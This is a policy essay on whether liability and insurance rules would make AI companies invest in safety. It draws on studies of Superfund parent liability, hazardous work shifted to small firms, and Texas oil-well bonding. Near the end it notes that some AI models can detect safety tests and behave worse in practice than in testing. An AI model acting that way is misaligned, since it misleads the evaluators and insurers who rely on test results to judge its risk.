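The economic models predict that firms take less care when somebody else will pay for the harm, and that firms with little money take less care than rich ones. Researchers can test these predictions in older industries, where courts and legislatures have sometimes changed who pays for a chemical spill or an abandoned oil well. These studies measure pollution, accidents and the movement of risky work between firms. They don't measure spending on AI safety, but they cover the choices AI companies would face if the law made them possessors.

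### Bestfoods and the parent company

In 1965 the American company CPC set up a subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant kept polluting the ground, as it had under its previous owner. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt in 1977. State officials then found thousands of leaking and even exploding drums of waste. The federal government sued CPC and others under the Superfund law of 1980, which makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay for the clean-up.

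The Superfund law barely defines "operator". In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company does not become the operator of a plant just by controlling the subsidiary that owns it. The parent has to help run the plant itself, in particular its waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules. A court can also make the parent pay if the parent misused the subsidiary, for example to commit fraud.

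The Court left open whether CPC had been an operator, because a CPC representative with no position at the subsidiary had played a conspicuous part in managing the plant's toxic risks. This creates much the same problem as the control test in the Monsanto case. A parent may become liable by sending its own experts to make a plant safer, when it might have avoided liability by leaving safety to the subsidiary. If an AI company put its riskiest agents into a subsidiary, a similar test would give it a reason to keep its best safety staff away from them.

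### Pollution after the ruling

Before *Bestfoods*, a parent company's liability depended on where its subsidiary's plant was. Seven of the regional federal appeals courts held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if they had the power to control it. The other courts already held parents liable only if they had misused the subsidiary. The ruling therefore gave new protection to the parents of about half the plants and changed little for the rest.

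In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2020) compared these two groups using the emissions that plants reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency from 1994 to 2003. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents had gained protection increased their toxic releases into the ground by about 5 to 9 percent relative to the other plants.

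Several details suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Ground pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company. Releases into air and water, which Superfund clean-ups seldom dealt with, showed no clear change either. The increase came from subsidiaries with weak credit scores. This makes sense because a parent has to worry about a clean-up bill only if its subsidiary can't pay, and the average Superfund clean-up cost $43 million.

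Higher production did not explain the plants' increased pollution. The plants became about 15 to 17 percent less likely to report waste-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment, but were about as likely as before to report better maintenance or record-keeping. If AI companies reacted the same way, they might keep their safety paperwork in order while cutting back on safety engineering.

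The main weakness is how Akey and Appel measured emissions. Nearly 85 percent of their observations show no ground emissions, while a few show enormous ones. To keep the largest plants from dominating the results, they added one to the number of pounds and took the logarithm. This common method can give misleading results.

Suppose one plant releases nothing and another releases 10,000 pounds. The next year, they release 100 and 9,000 pounds. Total pollution falls by 9 percent, but the average logarithm rises from 4.6 to 6.9 because the method gives heavy weight to the first plant's increase.

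Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, reran the analysis on the same data with Poisson regression, which uses the pounds directly. The estimated effect changed from a rise to a fall of about 5 percent, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 27 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. The new estimate therefore doesn't refute the original estimate of 5 to 9 percent, but it shows that the original is much less certain than it looked.

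Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, show that Poisson regression isn't always the best choice either, because the best method depends on how many zeros the data contain and how widely the nonzero values vary. They did not rerun the pollution study, but on other data, such as corporate patents, their preferred methods sometimes had less than half of Poisson regression's prediction error.

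The finding about production processes is more reliable because it uses only whether a plant reported an improvement, with no logarithm. It is also closer to the main question for AI, whether a firm still invests in safety when it no longer expects to pay for accidents. But it does not show how much money the plants saved or how much harm the missing improvements would have prevented.

### Small firms and dangerous work

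The parent companies in the *Bestfoods* study already had subsidiaries, but a company can also respond to liability by moving dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned by two former Allied employees. Allied sold it the raw materials and bought the finished pesticide. Kepone dust soon covered the factory floor, and emissions from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

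Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern across the US economy from 1967 to 1980. Changes in the law in the early 1970s increased companies' liability for diseases that workers develop many years after exposure to a dangerous substance. The delay gives companies time to move the work to a small firm, which may no longer exist when the workers fall ill.

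Ringleb and Wiggins compared how often small firms entered industries with different levels of risk. They link the legal changes to substantial changes in how often small firms entered the riskier industries, and suggest that companies were splitting off hazardous work. But a new small firm is only indirect evidence of this, since its founders may have had nothing to do with a larger company. Other changes in the 1970s, such as safety rules that applied only to larger firms, could also have favoured small ones.

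*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) examines a direct change from negligence to strict liability. Many US states have their own versions of the Superfund law for less serious sites. The number of states that held polluters strictly liable under these laws rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995, while the others relied on negligence. The study compares the number of people injured by chemical spills each year under the two rules.

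States with more spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability. After modelling the decision to adopt it, Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved the number of injuries. Without that step, states that used strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states that used negligence, and the gap was still about 40 percent after allowing for permanent differences between states.

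This estimate is fragile. The study predicted which states would adopt strict liability partly from their past spills and injuries. This assumes that past spills and injuries affect current injuries only through the law, but a state with many leaky plants last year probably still has them. That flaw would normally make strict liability look worse, so it doesn't obviously explain the favourable result. Even so, a result that swings from doubling injuries to halving them needs confirmation from better data. The federal Superfund law was also already in force, so the study measures only what the state laws added to it.

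They also found that in states with strict liability, 1 percent more plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with about 1.2 percent more injuries, while the number of larger plants had no clear link to injuries. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. This pattern would be expected if strict liability had led large companies to hand their riskiest work to small ones, but it does not prove that they did, because a plant with ten employees may belong to a very rich company.

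Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* concludes that small firms may have specialised in riskier work but that their number did not necessarily grow. This seems to conflict with the earlier evidence that small firms entered dangerous industries. Both findings could be right, since large companies can hand work to small firms that already exist. The two studies also cover different decades and harms, and a company has less time to avoid liability for a spill than for a disease that takes twenty years to appear.

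Liability can also give companies a reason to keep dangerous work in-house. An oil company that hires an independent tanker may escape paying for a spill, but it has less control over the ship's maintenance and crew. If the law makes the oil's owner pay no matter whose ship carried it, the company has more reason to use its own tankers. Shipping companies and cargo owners began looking for ways to reduce their exposure as soon as it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would effectively remove the dollar limits on their liability.

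AI developers might respond similarly. If they were liable no matter who ran the model, they would have a reason to keep it on their own servers instead of licensing copies to others. This rule might therefore increase their control over their models as well as their spending on safety.

### Insurance for Texas oil wells

Oil and gas drilling has many small firms that can go bankrupt after an accident or abandon a well without plugging it. In 2001 Texas began requiring drillers to have financial backing for damage they could not pay for themselves. They could buy it from private insurers, who based their prices partly on each driller's finances and safety record.

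*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used state records to study the rule's effects. Drillers renewed their licences in different months, so the rule reached some earlier than others, which made its effects easier to separate from those of oil prices. About 6 percent of producers left the market immediately. Those that left were mostly small and tended to have poor environmental records. Among small firms, production fell and environmental outcomes improved substantially. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

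After the change, violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly moved among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This strongly supports the prediction about firms that can't pay, because the change mattered most to firms that could previously have used bankruptcy to avoid paying for damage.

The comparison with large drillers can't by itself show how much of the improvement came from greater care and how much from careless firms drilling less or leaving. Both reduce pollution, but their consequences for AI would differ. Insurance that made small fine-tuners more careful would give the public the same services with less risk, whereas insurance that drove them out might leave a few large companies doing most of the fine-tuning, including some that careful small firms could have done well. Boomhower found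 that some expensive production disappeared altogether, but its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

Whether a deployer takes precautions can depend on how its insurer sets premiums. Suppose a deployer could spend $500,000 a year to cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. An insurer that noticed the difference could lower the annual premium from about $3 million to $1 million, leaving the deployer about $1.5 million better off each year. If the insurer charged every deployer $2 million, the deployer would spend the $500,000 and save nothing on its premium.

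The Texas rule also did not solve the problem of abandoned wells. Years later, the state still had more than 6,000 orphan wells, whose owners had disappeared or could not pay to plug them. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the required security depends on how many wells a company has. That number is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of what plugging the wells will cost. In one year during the pandemic, 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas.

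Other states have a similar problem. *Managing Environmental Liability* compares the bonds that drillers must post with what 13 state agencies spent on plugging orphan wells. In 11 of the states, the bonds were too small to cover the average cost. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) cites an estimate that, when 2021 ended, federal and tribal land had no fewer than 15,913 orphan wells that officials knew about. A bond of $10,000 gives a company little reason to plug a well if the work costs $40,000, because it can walk away and save $30,000. (These two amounts are invented.)

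### Selling the well

Companies can also pass on the responsibility for plugging a well by selling it. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a working paper, co-authored by the economist Catherine Hausman, that uses data from state regulators in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Large companies tend to transfer wells that no longer produce much to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, and these transfers are associated with greater environmental risks.

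That does not prove that companies sell the wells to avoid paying to plug them. A small company with low overheads may be better at running a well that produces two barrels a day. But the neighbours can still be left with an unplugged well, because the new owner is less likely to have the money to plug it.

One solution is to keep the seller liable. Opportune (2023), a consultancy, reports that US rules have always done this for offshore oil and gas. Former owners remain responsible for dismantling the wells and pipelines that existed when they sold the property. It says that by 2016, when the government proposed stricter financial requirements, taxpayers had never had to pay for this work. This is weaker evidence than the Texas study because Opportune seems unsympathetic to that proposal and did not make a controlled comparison with wells on land.

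The offshore rule would be attractive for licensed AI models because a developer that remained liable for the model it supplied would want to know whether the buyer was careful and insured. The rule also limits liability sensibly, since sellers do not have to pay to remove what later owners build. The AI equivalent would make the developer responsible for the original model but not for later fine-tuning. Because an accident may result from both, separating their effects would be much harder than counting the pipelines on the date of sale.

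### Applying the evidence to AI models

The oil and chemical studies may understate how easily AI companies could avoid becoming possessors. Allied Chemical needed another company with a working factory before it could hand over its pesticide business, and an oil company can sell a well only once. A deployer, by contrast, could set up a new company, rent computers and transfer a copy of its agent in an afternoon. If the new company lost a lawsuit, the deployer could start again with another copy.

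Training a frontier model is harder to shift to a company with no money, because it requires enormous amounts of computing power. The developer also has a valuable business to lose. The risk that companies will avoid liability by shifting work to a firm that can't pay therefore seems greatest for deployment and fine-tuning. This is a reason to require deployers of dangerous agents to carry insurance, or to make the developer pay when they can't, rather than relying on whichever company holds the copy of the model.

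Copying also makes AI harder to insure than oil wells. An insurer that covers 10,000 wells, each with a 1 percent yearly chance of an accident, can expect about 100 claims a year. If it covers 10,000 copies of one model, with a 1 percent yearly chance that a shared flaw makes all of them fail, the average number of claims is the same. But the insurer will usually have no claims, and then one year it will have 10,000. The premiums it has collected by then may cover only a small part of the damage.

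Insurers in Texas could also look at a driller's past violations. A newly released model has no such history, and its predecessor's record may be a poor guide. Insurers could use safety tests instead, but some models can detect tests. A deployer might then get a low premium for an agent that behaves worse in practice than it did in the tests.

Pollution is also easier to measure than AI accidents. Inspectors can test the water near a well, and US plants have to report their toxic releases every year. An AI company can miss its own accidents, as OpenAI at first did with the attack on Hugging Face. If companies report few AI accidents after a change in liability, they may have become more careful or less willing to look for accidents and disclose them, and researchers could not tell which from the number of reported accidents alone.

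The older studies suggest that it is better to measure precautions directly, as the EPA's records of process improvements do. Vietnam's AI law could provide a useful comparison, because it gives existing systems in health care, education and finance six months longer to comply than most others. During those six months, researchers could compare how much deployers in the two groups spend on testing, monitoring and insurance. They would need similar figures from before the law and a way to separate the effect of liability from that of the law's other safety duties. They would also have to check whether the riskiest agents had moved to companies too small to pay damages.
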